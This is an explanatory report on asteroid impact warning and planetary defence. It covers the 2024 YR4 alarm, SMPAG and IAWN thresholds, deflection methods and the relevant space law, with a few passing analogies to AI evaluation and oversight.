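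Brightness is therefore a proxy for size with a known error, whereas evaluators of AI models usually don't know the error in a test score. The error in asteroid size is still large. A 94-metre asteroid has 11 times the volume of a 42-metre one, and H itself can be wrong by half a magnitude, enough to double or halve the estimated volume.

The estimate of mass, which determines how much damage an impact would do, is more accurate than these figures suggest. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, point out that dark asteroids are larger than bright ones with the same H but tend to be less dense. By what they call an accident of nature, the two effects partly cancel, so brightness alone usually gives the mass to within a factor of about two.

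Radar, or an infrared telescope that detects an asteroid's heat, can measure its size more accurately. Webb's infrared observations eventually put 2024 YR4 at 60 metres, give or take 7. Radar would have been quicker, but the only suitable instrument still working, at Goldstone in California, could have reached the asteroid only until about 29 December. By the time anyone realized it deserved special attention, it was too far away. Lance Benner, a radar specialist at JPL, told Borzych that observations from the larger Arecibo radar, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have taken the asteroid off the risk list early on.

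### The Torino and Palermo scales

The Torino scale combines collision probability and impact energy into a single whole number from 0 to 10 for the public. Level 0 means no hazard worth public attention. Level 3 means at least a 1 percent chance of a collision that could cause localized destruction, and officials should pay attention if the possible collision is less than ten years away. NASA's *Torino Scale* reserves level 10 for a collision that is certain and could threaten civilization. Asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year and usually drop back quickly. Rayl (2005) reported that the scale was reworded to put more emphasis on the fact that further tracking nearly always brings the level down to 0.

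The Torino scale's simplicity has drawbacks, which Chesley and colleagues listed when they proposed a second scale for experts. The Torino scale ignores how soon an impact would happen, so a collision in 90 days scores the same as one in 90 years. Nearly identical cases can also fall on either side of a boundary between levels. This happened on the first day with 2024 YR4, when the two European centres put it at level 1 and NASA put it at level 0, although their probabilities almost matched. The scale also gives 0 to any impact below one megaton, even a certain one, so it would have given 0 to the Chelyabinsk explosion, which was about half a megaton.

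Chesley and colleagues called their alternative the Palermo scale. It compares the chance of a particular impact with the background chance that some object of at least the same energy will hit Earth before that date:

PS = log₁₀[P / (f × T)], with f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

Here P is the impact probability, T is the number of years until the impact, E is its energy in megatons of TNT, and f is the number of impacts per year with at least that energy. A score of 0 means the threat equals the background risk, 2 means it is 100 times as great, and −2 means it is one hundredth as great.

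For 2024 YR4 at its peak, P was 3.1 percent and T was 7.9 years. An asteroid with its brightness, standard values for albedo and density, and an impact speed of 17 kilometres per second would release about 8 megatons. The calculation then goes as follows:

- f = 0.03 × 8^(−0.8) = 0.0057 a year, or one impact every 176 years
- f × T = 0.0057 × 7.9 = 0.045
- P / (f × T) = 0.031 / 0.045 = 0.69
- PS = log₁₀(0.69) = −0.16

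By this measure, the most worrying asteroid in twenty years was slightly less dangerous than the background risk. But the score depends heavily on f. Chesley and colleagues fitted their formula to a 1994 estimate that relied largely on counts of lunar craters. More recent estimates suggest that objects over 50 metres hit only once every 1,000 years or more. With f at 0.001, the same formula gives a score of +0.6, or about four times the background risk.

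The Palermo scale is therefore more reliable for ranking asteroids than for judging whether one is more dangerous than the background risk, because a ranking depends more on everyone using the same f than on f being right. An error in mass also has a fairly small effect, since doubling the energy raises the score by only 0.24. Chesley and colleagues suggested that scores above −2 should be of moderate interest to the public, and that scores above 0 might justify concern.

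### The three thresholds

Neither scale was designed to determine when a government should act. SMPAG and IAWN began working on action thresholds in 2015, and SMPAG accepted three at a meeting in Vienna on 1 February 2017. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* defines them by probability, size and time. It also gives a value of H to use when astronomers know only the object's brightness.

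| Action | Probability | Size | Time to impact | H if size is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 m | No limit | 28 |
| Authorities start preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years | 27 |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Above 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years | 26 |

The first threshold starts at 10 metres because most objects larger than that could have some effect on the ground. SMPAG explains the 1 percent figure as a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late for people to act. It also thought that individuals and governments could understand the number, and that an occasional alert would show that IAWN was working.

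If the probabilities are accurate, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that reach 1 percent will miss Earth. A threshold of 10 percent would reduce that to about 90 in 100, but it would give governments less time, and IAWN would never have sent a warning about 2024 YR4. The 1 percent figure did not come from a cost-benefit calculation, and according to draft slides that SMPAG members discussed in 2017, it could change.

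The first threshold also departs from the logic of the Palermo scale. A 10-metre asteroid with a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth in ten years' time would score about −2.5 on that scale, several hundred times below the background risk, because objects that small hit Earth often. It would still be at the threshold where IAWN has to warn governments. That makes sense if warnings are meant to help the people a particular asteroid might hit, since knowing that similar asteroids are common doesn't help them.

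The second threshold is higher because preparing on the ground requires a reasonably clear risk corridor, which SMPAG expected to have once the chance of impact passed 10 percent. The threshold's size limit is low because of the damage at Chelyabinsk.

The third threshold is again 1 percent because space missions take so long to prepare. With several decades' notice, agencies could first send a spacecraft to study the asteroid, perhaps leaving a radio transponder on it to track its orbit more precisely. The minimum size is 50 metres because nobody would mount a deflection mission against an object of 10 or 20 metres.

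The brightness values are approximate. SMPAG used whole numbers for simplicity, but each implies a different albedo, the share of sunlight a surface reflects. An H of 28 matches 10 metres only at an albedo of about 11 percent, and an H of 26 matches 50 metres only at 3 percent. An asteroid of average albedo with an H of 26 would be only about 21 metres across. SMPAG meant to be cautious, since a dark 50-metre asteroid could otherwise be overlooked. As a result, it may start planning missions against objects too small to need them.

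The thresholds are guidance. In 2025, SMPAG used its discretion to put off mission planning for 2024 YR4 because the asteroid's size and impact probability were both close to the thresholds and more observations were coming.

People who work with the thresholds sometimes misstate them. In April 2024, NASA and other US agencies held an exercise about a fictional asteroid that might hit Earth in 2038. In the *Read-Ahead Information* that NASA gave participants, the impact probability reaches 2.7 percent on 15 October 2023 and crosses IAWN's warning threshold, but SMPAG starts studying missions only on 18 November, when the probability passes 10 percent. Under the agreed criteria, SMPAG would have started in October, almost five weeks earlier.

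The document gives no reason for using 10 percent, even though it cites the SMPAG report that sets the threshold at 1 percent. The most likely explanation is that someone confused this threshold with the one for preparing on the ground. Five weeks would hardly matter with 14 years to go, but could matter in an emergency with less warning. The discrepancy also matters because an exercise is supposed to teach officials the real rules.

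### What the surveys miss

The thresholds apply only to known asteroids. More than nine in ten asteroids big enough to destroy a city have not been found, so they have no calculated orbit or impact probability to compare with a threshold.

NASA estimated in 2024 that surveys had found 43 percent of 140-metre objects, and a year later it raised the estimate to 45 percent. At that pace, the surveys would need about two more decades to reach Congress's goal of 90 percent.

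Ground telescopes also miss asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun. 2024 YR4 came from the daytime sky, and ATLAS found it two days after its closest approach. A few asteroids have orbits entirely inside Earth's and never appear far from the Sun. The Sun can also interrupt tracking of a known asteroid. In the 2024 exercise, the hypothetical asteroid was too faint and too close to the Sun to observe for seven months, so officials could not refine their estimate of a 72 percent chance of impact during that time.

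Very small objects are often detected only shortly before impact. ESA's system for spotting imminent impacts typically catches a few a year, two to twelve hours before they hit, according to Torbet (2026), in *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid*.

NASA expected two new telescopes together to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys do. In May 2025, Borzych reported that the first, a large survey telescope at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, was due to start work that year. NASA planned to launch the second, an infrared space telescope called NEO Surveyor, no earlier than September 2027. Like other ground telescopes, Rubin has difficulty observing near the Sun, so covering more of that region depends on space telescopes such as NEO Surveyor.

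More discoveries will also mean more alarms. Two asteroids have reached level 3 or above on the Torino scale in the past 25 years. If such cases increased in line with discoveries, there would be nearly one a year, although better telescopes should also settle many of these cases sooner. SMPAG chose its 1 percent threshold when asteroids rarely crossed it, and may have to reconsider it if governments start receiving yearly warnings about asteroids that then miss.

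## How does an asteroid warning reach governments, and what happened in 2025?

The three calculation centres post their asteroid impact probabilities online, so the probability that triggers a warning is public from the start. Getting it to governments in a form they can use takes several more steps, which IAWN had taken only in exercises before January 2025.

### From three calculations to 193 governments

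The three centres must first agree that the impact probability has passed 1 percent. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), IAWN's steering committee began to coordinate its 2025 notice only after the centres had agreed. The committee settles the wording, and IAWN's coordinating officer, who works for NASA, emails the notice to the chair of SMPAG and to UNOOSA. UNOOSA then sends a circular to the national delegations of all 193 UN member states. This arrangement is based on General Assembly resolutions and passages in COPUOS's annual reports.

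Waiting for all three centres protects against a mistake by one of them, but it could delay a warning if they disagreed. The agreed threshold does not specify whose estimate counts. In January 2025, ESA's estimate was almost at the threshold when NASA's was only half as high. If both had been slightly higher, only ESA's would have crossed the threshold, and IAWN would have had to choose between delaying a warning and sending one that NASA's centre did not support. The estimates converged within days, so IAWN never faced that choice.

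### How the United States passes a warning on

Each government decides what to do with the circular. The American procedure is unusually well documented, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021). It starts at NASA rather than the UN because NASA runs one of the three centres. The head of NASA notifies offices in order of priority, starting with the National Security Council and the White House science office, then military command centres and the State Department. The list includes the Department of Homeland Security if an impact would affect US territory. NASA sends these notices by both email and telephone, and checks the contact list every year.

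The group that wrote the protocols also clarified that NASA does not need White House approval before it notifies other agencies. This matters most when an impact may be only hours away. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then warns state and local officials through its usual channels, and the State Department notifies other countries as needed. The White House assigned these roles in 2010, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Specifies Agency Responsibilities for NEO Threats*.

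The protocols include a question-and-answer sheet for duty officers, who may never have seen an asteroid warning. The sheet explains what an asteroid is and why NASA cannot be sure where one will hit, so that the officers can work out whom to call and how fast.

Other countries may have much less in place. *Planetary Defence*, a paper on Australia's position written after the 2025 alarm, offers only an "indicative approach" to connecting the Australian government with IAWN. A circular that reaches a country's diplomats in Vienna will not help much if nobody has decided which office at home should receive it.

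### The notification form

IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), the first formal notice, has six main fields, followed by notes and diagrams.

| Field | Entry on 29 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Impact probability | 1.3%, as calculated by the NASA and ESA centres with NEODyS |
| Date of potential impact | 22 December 2032 |
| Risk corridor | Eastern Pacific, northern South America, Atlantic, Africa, Arabian Sea, South Asia |
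| Size | Most likely 40–90 m |
| Expected damage | Severe blast damage, in the unlikely event of an impact |
| When new information will come | Through early April 2025, then from June 2028 |

The first field names the centres, so a government can look up their figures. The notes also state that the asteroid has an almost 99 percent chance of missing Earth.

Astronomers can give an exact date for an unlikely impact because they know when Earth will reach the place where the two orbits nearly meet. They are unsure how close the asteroid will be at that moment.

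The risk corridor is deliberately vague. Borzych explains that NASA thought it irresponsible to assess particular places when the probability of impact was about 1 percent, because that would ignore the much wider region of space in which the asteroid would miss Earth. But a disaster agency can do little planning with a list of oceans and continents.

The size range turned out to be sound. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives a diameter of about 61 metres. IAWN's notes put blast damage as far as 50 kilometres from the impact for an asteroid at the larger end of the range, while *Protecting Earth from the asteroid impact hazard* (Kofler) gives a radius of up to 80 kilometres for a 60-metre asteroid. Neither source defines the level of damage it counts, so an emergency planner could not tell which figure to use.

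The last field is perhaps the most useful, because it lets governments know how long they will have to wait. IAWN added in the notes that by April the probability could rise to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall below 1 percent, so readers had no reason to be shocked when the figure went up. This field would also be one of the easiest to reuse in an AI warning, since it needs only a schedule of further tests.

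IAWN's form has no field for whether anyone could stop the asteroid. The American template has a yes-or-no field for this, but IAWN leaves the question to SMPAG. The notes in the 2025 notice also twice call the asteroid "2025 YR4" instead of "2024 YR4", a small mistake that a second reader should have caught.

### A slow start

After its discovery on 27 December 2024, the asteroid reached level 1 on the Torino scale within days. JPL alerted NASA headquarters on 31 December. Astronomers who calculate orbits were watching it by then, but most of those who study asteroids' size and composition were not, because no automatic system alerted them. NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed the asteroid until 2 January, but its observers had not heard about it. Andy Rivkin, who later led the proposal to use the Webb telescope, learned of it on 14 January from Rusty Schweickart, a former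 astronaut at the private B612 Foundation.

Meanwhile, wildfires had closed JPL. Its servers shut down on 8 January for the first time in decades, and 150 of its staff lost their homes. Davide Farnocchia kept calculating the asteroid's orbit from his house in Idaho, and the two European centres were still running.

In mid-January, Farnocchia told NASA that the asteroid's impact probability would likely reach 1 percent in late February or early March. This forecast did not mean the current estimate was too low, because the chance of a sudden fall balanced the likely rise. The probability passed 1 percent on 27 January, weeks earlier than he expected.

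### Three days from threshold to circular

Kelly Fast, IAWN's coordinating officer, alerted the steering committee the same day. On the evening of 28 January, Washington time, she sent the required notices to US agencies, with the words "This is not an exercise." A new president had taken office eight days earlier, and NASA had some trouble finding out whom to contact. Fast included FEMA even though the risk corridor did not cross the United States.

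She and the committee spent the next day on the wording of the international notice. At 9:23 that evening, when it was already 30 January in Vienna, she emailed it to UNOOSA and SMPAG. UNOOSA told member states later that day.

US agencies had therefore received a formal notice about 24 hours before the UN did, much like the head start NASA had wanted in 1998. This time it gave them little advantage, because JPL's public website already showed the asteroid at level 3. A three-day process is fast enough for an impact nearly eight years away. For an object found a few hours before it hits, the UN route would be too slow to help, and governments would depend on direct calls.

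SMPAG's steering committee met by video on 31 January and judged it too early to start planning space missions. On 5 February, SMPAG confirmed that specific recommendations would be premature. It planned to reconsider around the end of April, when the asteroid would fade from view, or sooner if the threat grew. NASA had also reasoned that waiting would lose little time.

### Rules for the next notice

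The probability was changing almost daily, so IAWN had to decide which changes deserved another formal notice. In the minutes of its 4 February meeting in Vienna, IAWN (2025) lists three cases in which it would write again about 2024 YR4:

- The probability rises above 10 percent, the agreed level for starting preparations on the ground.
- The probability falls below 1 percent, which calls for an all-clear.
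- The probability is still above 1 percent when the asteroid fades from view, around April 2025.

The third rule covered the most awkward outcome, in which governments would have had to wait until June 2028 for new observations. A final notice would have given them the best information available for those three years.

Deciding this early meant the committee did not have to argue about each new figure while reporters waited. But it also meant the formal notices left out most of what happened. The probability of impact more than doubled after the first notice without triggering a second, so a government that read only the notices would not have learned of the 3.1 percent peak until the all-clear. Governments could follow the daily figures online only if someone on their staff knew to look for them.

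The committee wrote the rules six days after the first notice, and only for this asteroid. Adopting them for all future cases would save the next committee from writing its own during an alarm.

### The peak and the all-clear

Moonlight prevented new observations between 9 and 15 February, as Micheli and colleagues describe. When observing resumed, single measurements from two telescopes raised NASA's estimate of the impact probability to its peak of 3.1 percent on 18 February, the most widely reported figure of the episode. That same evening, data from a third telescope indicated that the estimate would drop to 2.5 percent.

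Borzych reports that the probability fell below 1 percent by 20 February, while IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gives the date as 21 February. IAWN kept watching to confirm the drop and sent the all-clear on 24 February, when the probability was 0.004 percent, or 1 in 26,000. UNOOSA passed that notice to member states as well.

The short delay allowed IAWN to send a much stronger message. On the first day the impact probability was below 1 percent, IAWN could have reported only that the asteroid was under the threshold, and another observation might have pushed it back over. By 24 February, IAWN could write that there was no significant potential for an impact in the next century.

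### The Moon

As more observations ruled out a collision between 2024 YR4 and Earth, the chance that it would hit the Moon rose to about 4 percent by May 2025, higher than the peak for Earth. *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* cites studies in which debris from a lunar impact could expose satellites in low orbits to as much as 1,000 times the normal number of tiny particle strikes for a few days.

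IAWN's thresholds cover only impacts on Earth. Its web page *2024 YR4* lists only the two notices from early 2025, neither of which concerns the Moon. So a 4 percent chance of a lunar impact, which might have damaged satellites many countries rely on, did not trigger a formal warning. The page also records that on 5 March 2026 NASA and ESA ruled out a lunar impact. The asteroid should pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon, according to KRDO.

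### What the participants learned

At the February meeting, Farnocchia said that several calculation centres could check one another's results and carry on if one of them went offline. The wildfires had just shown that a centre could go offline.

He also wanted trusted observers to handle searches of old photographs. A measurement from years ago can shift a calculated orbit a great deal, so a mistaken one can do serious harm. During the alarm, someone claimed to have found the asteroid in a 2018 image, but the asteroid would have been far too faint for that telescope to record, and astronomers rejected the claim. The Minor Planet Center has since begun setting up a committee to review such submissions.

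Farnocchia's third piece of advice was to simulate how future observations might change the impact probability. His own simulations assumed that astronomers would measure the asteroid's position to within 50 milliarcseconds, roughly the apparent width of a coin 100 kilometres away. On 4 February, the simulations suggested that the probability would likely drop below 0.1 percent. There was a small but real chance that it would still be significant when the asteroid faded from view, and the committee's rules covered both outcomes.

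NASA and ESA also published their first web pages on the asteroid at the same time, with matching information. According to the notes of IAWN's October 2025 meeting, Richard Moissl, head of ESA's planetary defence office, praised the decision to resolve differences between the centres' numbers before posting them (IAWN, 2025).

That practice resembles the confidential reviews that astronomers criticized around 2000. The main difference is that the measurements are now public, so an outsider who suspects the centres of hiding something can run the calculation independently. Given that, a delay of a few hours to check a figure seems reasonable, though it would be harder to defend if the centres also controlled access to the measurements.

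The participants fixed some problems quickly. When the asteroid 2025 FA22 reached level 1 in April 2025, with about a 1 in 8,300 chance of impact, IAWN tested an automatic alert. Observers used the asteroid's safe pass by Earth that September as a practice run.

### What the public heard

Over four weeks, the alarm led to more than 75 news reports, and NASA's posts about it on X each drew hundreds of thousands of views. ESA's communications staff called it the agency's top item. These measures of attention give little idea of whether people understood the risk or were frightened by it.

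NASA made few statements early on because it did not want to dramatize a risk that would probably disappear. ESA advised its European partners to be open about the known facts, avoid speculation, and point out that a 1 percent chance of impact is a 99 percent chance of a miss. On 29 January, a senior NASA official asked outside groups not to put detailed risk corridors online because the estimates were still rough. Some participants later found this request confusing, since anyone could work out the corridors from public data.

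More importantly, officials "didn't really say" to the public that a mission to stop the asteroid by 2032 would have left no room for error, according to Patrick Michel, a member of IAWN's steering committee. He told Scientific American that this was because they were fairly sure the risk would go away.

They were right about the risk, but the omission fits poorly with ESA's advice to be open. If the probability had kept rising, people in the corridor would have discovered that experts had known for weeks how hard the asteroid would be to stop. It might have been better to say early on that time was short, and that this was one reason for the intense effort to observe the asteroid.

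### What one false alarm can prove

"False alarm" is a slightly unfair name for a warning that put the chance of impact at 1.3 percent. The miss also doesn't show whether the probabilities were accurate, because it fits an accurate estimate and an overestimate about equally well. The asteroid had about a 97 percent chance of missing if the peak figure of 3.1 percent was correct, and was almost certain to miss if astronomers had overestimated the danger and the real chance of impact was close to zero.

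Testing the figures properly would take many such cases, and there have been very few. Before 2024, only two asteroids had risen above level 1 on the Torino scale, according to *2024 YR4* (2026).

The episode is better evidence about the warning process. A notice went from the calculation centres to the UN's member states in three days, and an all-clear later went out by the same route. The Space Review reported that Nicky Fox, NASA's head of science, told Congress the formal notification had "wrung out some of the kinks." Most of the favourable assessments come from people who ran the process, but the dates and documents support them on this point.

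The alarm also cost little money. Nobody evacuated a city or built a spacecraft, and the response mainly took up the time of astronomers and large telescopes. The 2021 protocols put the price of a mission to prevent an impact at $400 million to $800 million. The work was still intense for a small field. Kathryn Kumamoto, who runs the planetary defense programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told Scientific American that the asteroid "easily overwhelmed everything else that we were doing." It also interrupted a SMPAG exercise about an imaginary asteroid. These groups might not have been able to handle two serious cases at once.

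The steps that would have followed a worsening threat remain untested in a real case. When someone at the October meeting asked how the real case had differed from SMPAG's exercises, SMPAG chair Detlef Koschny replied that the group "never got that far." IAWN has sent notices of a certain impact only in exercises. *Simulated Impact Threat Scenario* (Fast, 2025), a conference presentation, describes one such exercise, in which the risk corridor had narrowed to 470 kilometres across Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

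A real notice like that would strain international cooperation much more than the one in 2025 did. Michel noted that countries on poor terms had discussed 2024 YR4 together, but they only had to share information. To deflect the asteroid, the countries in its corridor would have needed help from the few that can launch such a mission, above all the United States, which was not at risk itself. Some specialists wondered whether the US government would have helped freely, asked for something in return, or done nothing.

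## Who decides whether to deflect an asteroid?

No treaty gives anyone the authority to decide for the world whether to deflect an asteroid. Governments that can send a spacecraft to an asteroid decide for themselves whether to do so, within the limits of general space law, and the rest have to ask for help. SMPAG, the advisory group of space agencies, can work out which missions might succeed, but it cannot make anyone fly them.

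### What SMPAG may do

The *Terms of Reference for the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2019) allow the group, known as SMPAG, to evaluate deflection methods, prepare standard mission designs, propose which agency should do which job, and recommend by how much an asteroid must miss Earth. The terms create no obligation to act, or even to share information. Since each member pays for its own work, a recommendation becomes a mission only if some government adopts and funds it.

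The steering committee makes nearly all its decisions by consensus, so any member can block a recommendation. An outnumbered member can record its position in writing. The exception is the choice of chair, which needs only a simple majority. The chair should normally rotate every two years, but in October 2025 the members agreed unanimously to keep ESA in the post for 2026 and 2027, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*.

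Johnson (2025), in *Security, policy, and legal challenges of planetary defense*, notes that SMPAG normally meets only twice a year, for a few days at a time. He expects that in a real emergency, agencies would lose time arguing, within and between governments, over who is responsible.

### From a warning to a recommendation

SMPAG's *Planetary Defense Action Plan* (2018) is an unfinished draft. Its cross-references are blank, its appendices have not been added, and it defines a "short warning" as a few years in one place and up to a decade in another. NASA still listed it among the key documents for the April 2024 exercise described in its *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5* (2024).

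When an asteroid crosses the threshold for mission planning, IAWN tells SMPAG's chair. SMPAG's members then meet to assess the threat and compare ways of stopping it. They are supposed to draw on lists of rockets, spacecraft and launch sites that each country keeps up to date. Once they agree on a recommendation, they brief the UN's member states. If the states support it, they tell the UN what they will do.

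The written procedure ends there, and governments would have to improvise the rest. It doesn't settle how many states must agree, who pays, or what happens if two states want different missions. SMPAG suggested airing grievances first within the group and then in a COPUOS working group, but COPUOS also works by consensus. It is similarly unclear who could order a halt to a dangerous AI system.

It is not even certain how SMPAG's recommendations would reach governments. Under the draft plan, SMPAG would brief all UN member states, but under its terms of reference, it would go directly to the governments that would pay for a mission and ask them to inform COPUOS. During the 2024 exercise, SMPAG's chair described a third process, in which COPUOS receives the recommendations and passes them on. Under the terms of reference, a country that is in danger but has no rockets could be among the last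 to hear.

SMPAG's estimates of how long the work would take leave little time to sort this out.

| Step | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Design and launch a spacecraft to study the asteroid | 2–3 years |
| Study the asteroid up close | Months to 2 years |
| Design the deflection mission | Months to 1 year |
| Approve the money | Weeks to months |
| Build and test the deflection spacecraft | 1–3 years |
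| Approve the launch | Weeks to months |
| Launch and fly to the asteroid | Months to years |

Without the optional study mission, these steps together take about two years at best and well over five if they go slowly. The deflection also has to happen years before the impact date to do much good, so a mission against 2024 YR4 would have had no room for error. SMPAG thought the biggest uncertainty in the schedule would probably come from society rather than engineering, and that governments might have to approve funding before anyone knew whether the asteroid would hit.

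### The available methods

Hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft is the only way of deflecting one that has been tested in space. On 26 September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft, which weighed about half a tonne, hit Dimorphos at roughly 6 kilometres per second. Dimorphos is a moonlet about 150 metres across that orbits a larger asteroid. The collision shortened its 11-hour-55-minute orbit by about 33 minutes and changed its speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. Most of that push came from debris flying off the surface, like exhaust from a rocket.

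DART cost $325 million and took four years to develop. ESA launched a follow-up mission, Hera, in October 2024, and it is due to arrive in late 2026. Hera is meant to measure the mass of Dimorphos and inspect the damage, so that engineers can predict how a different asteroid would respond. China has announced a similar test, in which one spacecraft would hit a small asteroid while another observed.

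A few millimetres per second can be enough if the push comes early. A push along the asteroid's direction of travel changes the length of its year, so it reaches Earth's orbit slightly earlier or later than before, and the difference grows with every lap. A common rule of thumb is

shift ≈ 3 × Δv × t

where Δv is the change in speed and t is the time left before impact. With DART's 2.7 millimetres per second and ten years to go, the shift is 3 × 0.0027 metres per second × 315 million seconds, or about 2,550 kilometres. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so an asteroid heading for the middle of Earth would still hit. Turning that hit into a miss would take about 7 millimetres per second ten years ahead, or 34 if only two years were left.

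SMPAG's draft plan fits this rough calculation. For a 150-metre asteroid found five years before impact, SMPAG expected to need several spacecraft, each at least ten times as heavy as DART. Other methods suit longer or shorter warning times, as NASA explained to participants before the 2024 exercise.

| Method | How it works | Warning needed | Tried on an asteroid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic impactor | A spacecraft rams the asteroid | Must hit several years before the impact date | Once, by DART |
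| Ion beam | A spacecraft fires its thruster at the asteroid for months or years | Generally a decade or more | No |
| Gravity tractor | A spacecraft stays close by, and its slight gravity pulls the asteroid | Generally a decade or more | No |
| Nuclear device | X-rays from a nearby explosion vaporize part of the surface, and the recoil pushes the asteroid | Less than the others, but may fail if very late | No |
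| Evacuation | People leave the danger zone | Weeks to months, if the location is known | Not applicable |

The ion beam and gravity tractor are slow but allow more control, since operators can watch the orbit change and adjust. SMPAG rated both moderately ready in 2018, which seems generous because NASA still described them as concepts in 2024. An ESA representative at the exercise hoped to fly an ion beam test within ten years.

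A nuclear device can deliver a much larger push than any other method. SMPAG rates its readiness as high, presumably because the explosives already exist. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) describes a possible alternative when warning is short, in which a series of fast, dense projectiles would break the asteroid into pieces small enough to burn up in the atmosphere. Lubin is one of the scientists developing this idea, which has not yet been tested on a real asteroid.

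If the warning comes only weeks or months ahead, SMPAG expects that governments will probably only be able to warn people and protect them on the ground. Each government can do this alone, but it may find the decision just as hard. Johnson asks readers to imagine a politician who evacuates a city, only for the asteroid to miss. There is also no disaster-planning counterpart to IAWN and SMPAG, which participants in the 2024 exercise identified as a gap.

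### When a deflection falls short

Deflecting an asteroid moves its impact point along the risk corridor until the asteroid misses Earth. If the push is too weak, the asteroid hits somewhere else in the corridor. A specialist at the 2024 exercise confirmed that a series of kinetic impactors, or an ion beam, would move the impact point across other countries before the asteroid missed Earth.

The corridor in that exercise ran from the South Pacific across North America, the Atlantic, Spain and Portugal, and along North Africa to Saudi Arabia. If the asteroid were heading for the eastern United States, deflecting it would move the impact point either west across the rest of North America or east across the Atlantic and then Spain, Portugal and North Africa, including Egypt. American engineers might have good technical reasons for pushing it east, but Egyptians would then face a new risk, and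 no rule would entitle them to a say.

Kendal and colleagues report that SMPAG's legal working group called shifting the risk from one region to another "extremely problematic". They also give the moral argument for leaving the asteroid alone, which is that a state causes the impact if it moves the asteroid onto another country but not if it does nothing. But doing nothing could mean letting a city be destroyed to avoid a small chance of harming a village. Comparing expected deaths would usually favour deflection, though the people in the village might not accept that reasoning.

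A push large enough to leave a wide margin for error reduces the problem. Planners could send more impactors than they expect to need, or use a single nuclear device. In the 2024 scenario, one nuclear device would have been enough even if the asteroid turned out to be unusually heavy, while participants heard that kinetic deflection might take between one and 12 spacecraft. A nuclear device may therefore be the method least likely to leave the asteroid heading for someone else, although it also raises the most serious legal problems.

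### Could someone aim an asteroid?

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised a different objection, that a state able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Many more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so there would be many more chances to misuse the technology than to use it well. Because large impacts are rare, they argued, building a deflection system before anyone needed it could create a bigger danger than the one it was meant to remove.

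The usual reply is that an asteroid would make a terrible weapon. Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes, so to hit it at all, an attacker would have to control the asteroid's arrival time to within minutes, years in advance. To hit a chosen country, they would have to control it to within around half a minute. Astronomers in other countries would probably notice the orbit changing in time for a response. A state with the rockets to attempt this could instead build missiles that arrive within an hour. Kendal and colleagues cite the astronomer David Morrison's view that practical constraints have mostly discredited the idea of using asteroids as weapons.

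This reply is convincing for a harmless asteroid, but less so for one already on course to hit Earth. Moving the impact point from one country to another might take a shift of only about a thousand kilometres, and a state could present it as a deflection that fell short. Morrison himself expected nations to disagree about where to aim a threatening asteroid. Deliberate redirection of this kind would be extremely rare, since it requires both an asteroid that is going to hit and a hostile government able to reach it.

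Suspicion that deflection technology is meant as a weapon could cause trouble much sooner, because the rockets for a kinetic impactor resemble anti-satellite weapons and a laser that can vaporize rock can also damage a satellite. At the 2024 exercise, a representative of US Space Command said the military would want to keep a low profile for this reason.

### Nuclear devices and the law

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit or station them in space, and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions there. The test ban followed a 1.4-megaton American test in 1962, 400 kilometres up, that damaged satellites and disrupted communications and power. China and France never joined the 1963 treaty, so it would not bind every country that might want to use a nuclear device.

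SMPAG set up its legal working group in 2016 to advise it on questions about deflecting asteroids, according to its *Terms of Reference* (2023). The group concluded that a nuclear device intended for an asteroid would still count as a nuclear weapon.

Kendal and colleagues argue that the test ban might not apply to an explosion in deep space, because its purpose was to keep radioactivity out of the human environment. But they concede that the plain wording suggests that it does. An argument from purpose would be a weak basis for launching a nuclear device while other nuclear powers were deciding whether to believe the explanation.

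The UN Security Council could approve an exception, but any of its five permanent members could veto it. US government lawyers at the 2024 exercise raised this option, along with building a coalition of countries to support the mission. A Defense Department participant suggested revising the Outer Space Treaty, which State Department officials strongly opposed because states might never ratify the new version. Kendal and colleagues also advise against reopening the treaty.

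One participant asked how the United States would feel if a hostile country in the risk corridor decided to send a nuclear device without consulting anyone. The question is awkward because the same law would apply to both countries. If American officials would want to be consulted in that case, they have a reason to agree now on how consultation would work.

### Liability and the duty to help

In an exercise at the 2015 Planetary Defense Conference, a kinetic impactor broke up a 300-metre asteroid, and an 80-metre fragment exploded over Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh. It is unclear whether Bangladesh could claim compensation if this really happened.

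Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. The drafters were thinking of falling rockets and satellites. An asteroid is not a "space object" in this sense, but a court might decide that a spacecraft that broke it up had caused the damage. If several states launch a mission together, a victim can claim from any of them.

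Johnson doubts that anyone would apply such a strict rule to an honest attempt to save lives, and he wants states to give the rescuers broad protection. Kendal and colleagues worry more that the rule could deter a rescue, because a state that doesn't attempt one owes nothing. They suggest that if many countries adopted a detailed SMPAG plan, the launch might count as a joint one, which would spread the cost among them. They admit that current law is unlikely to support this reading. Full protection for rescuers, however, could leave Bangladesh with no claim.

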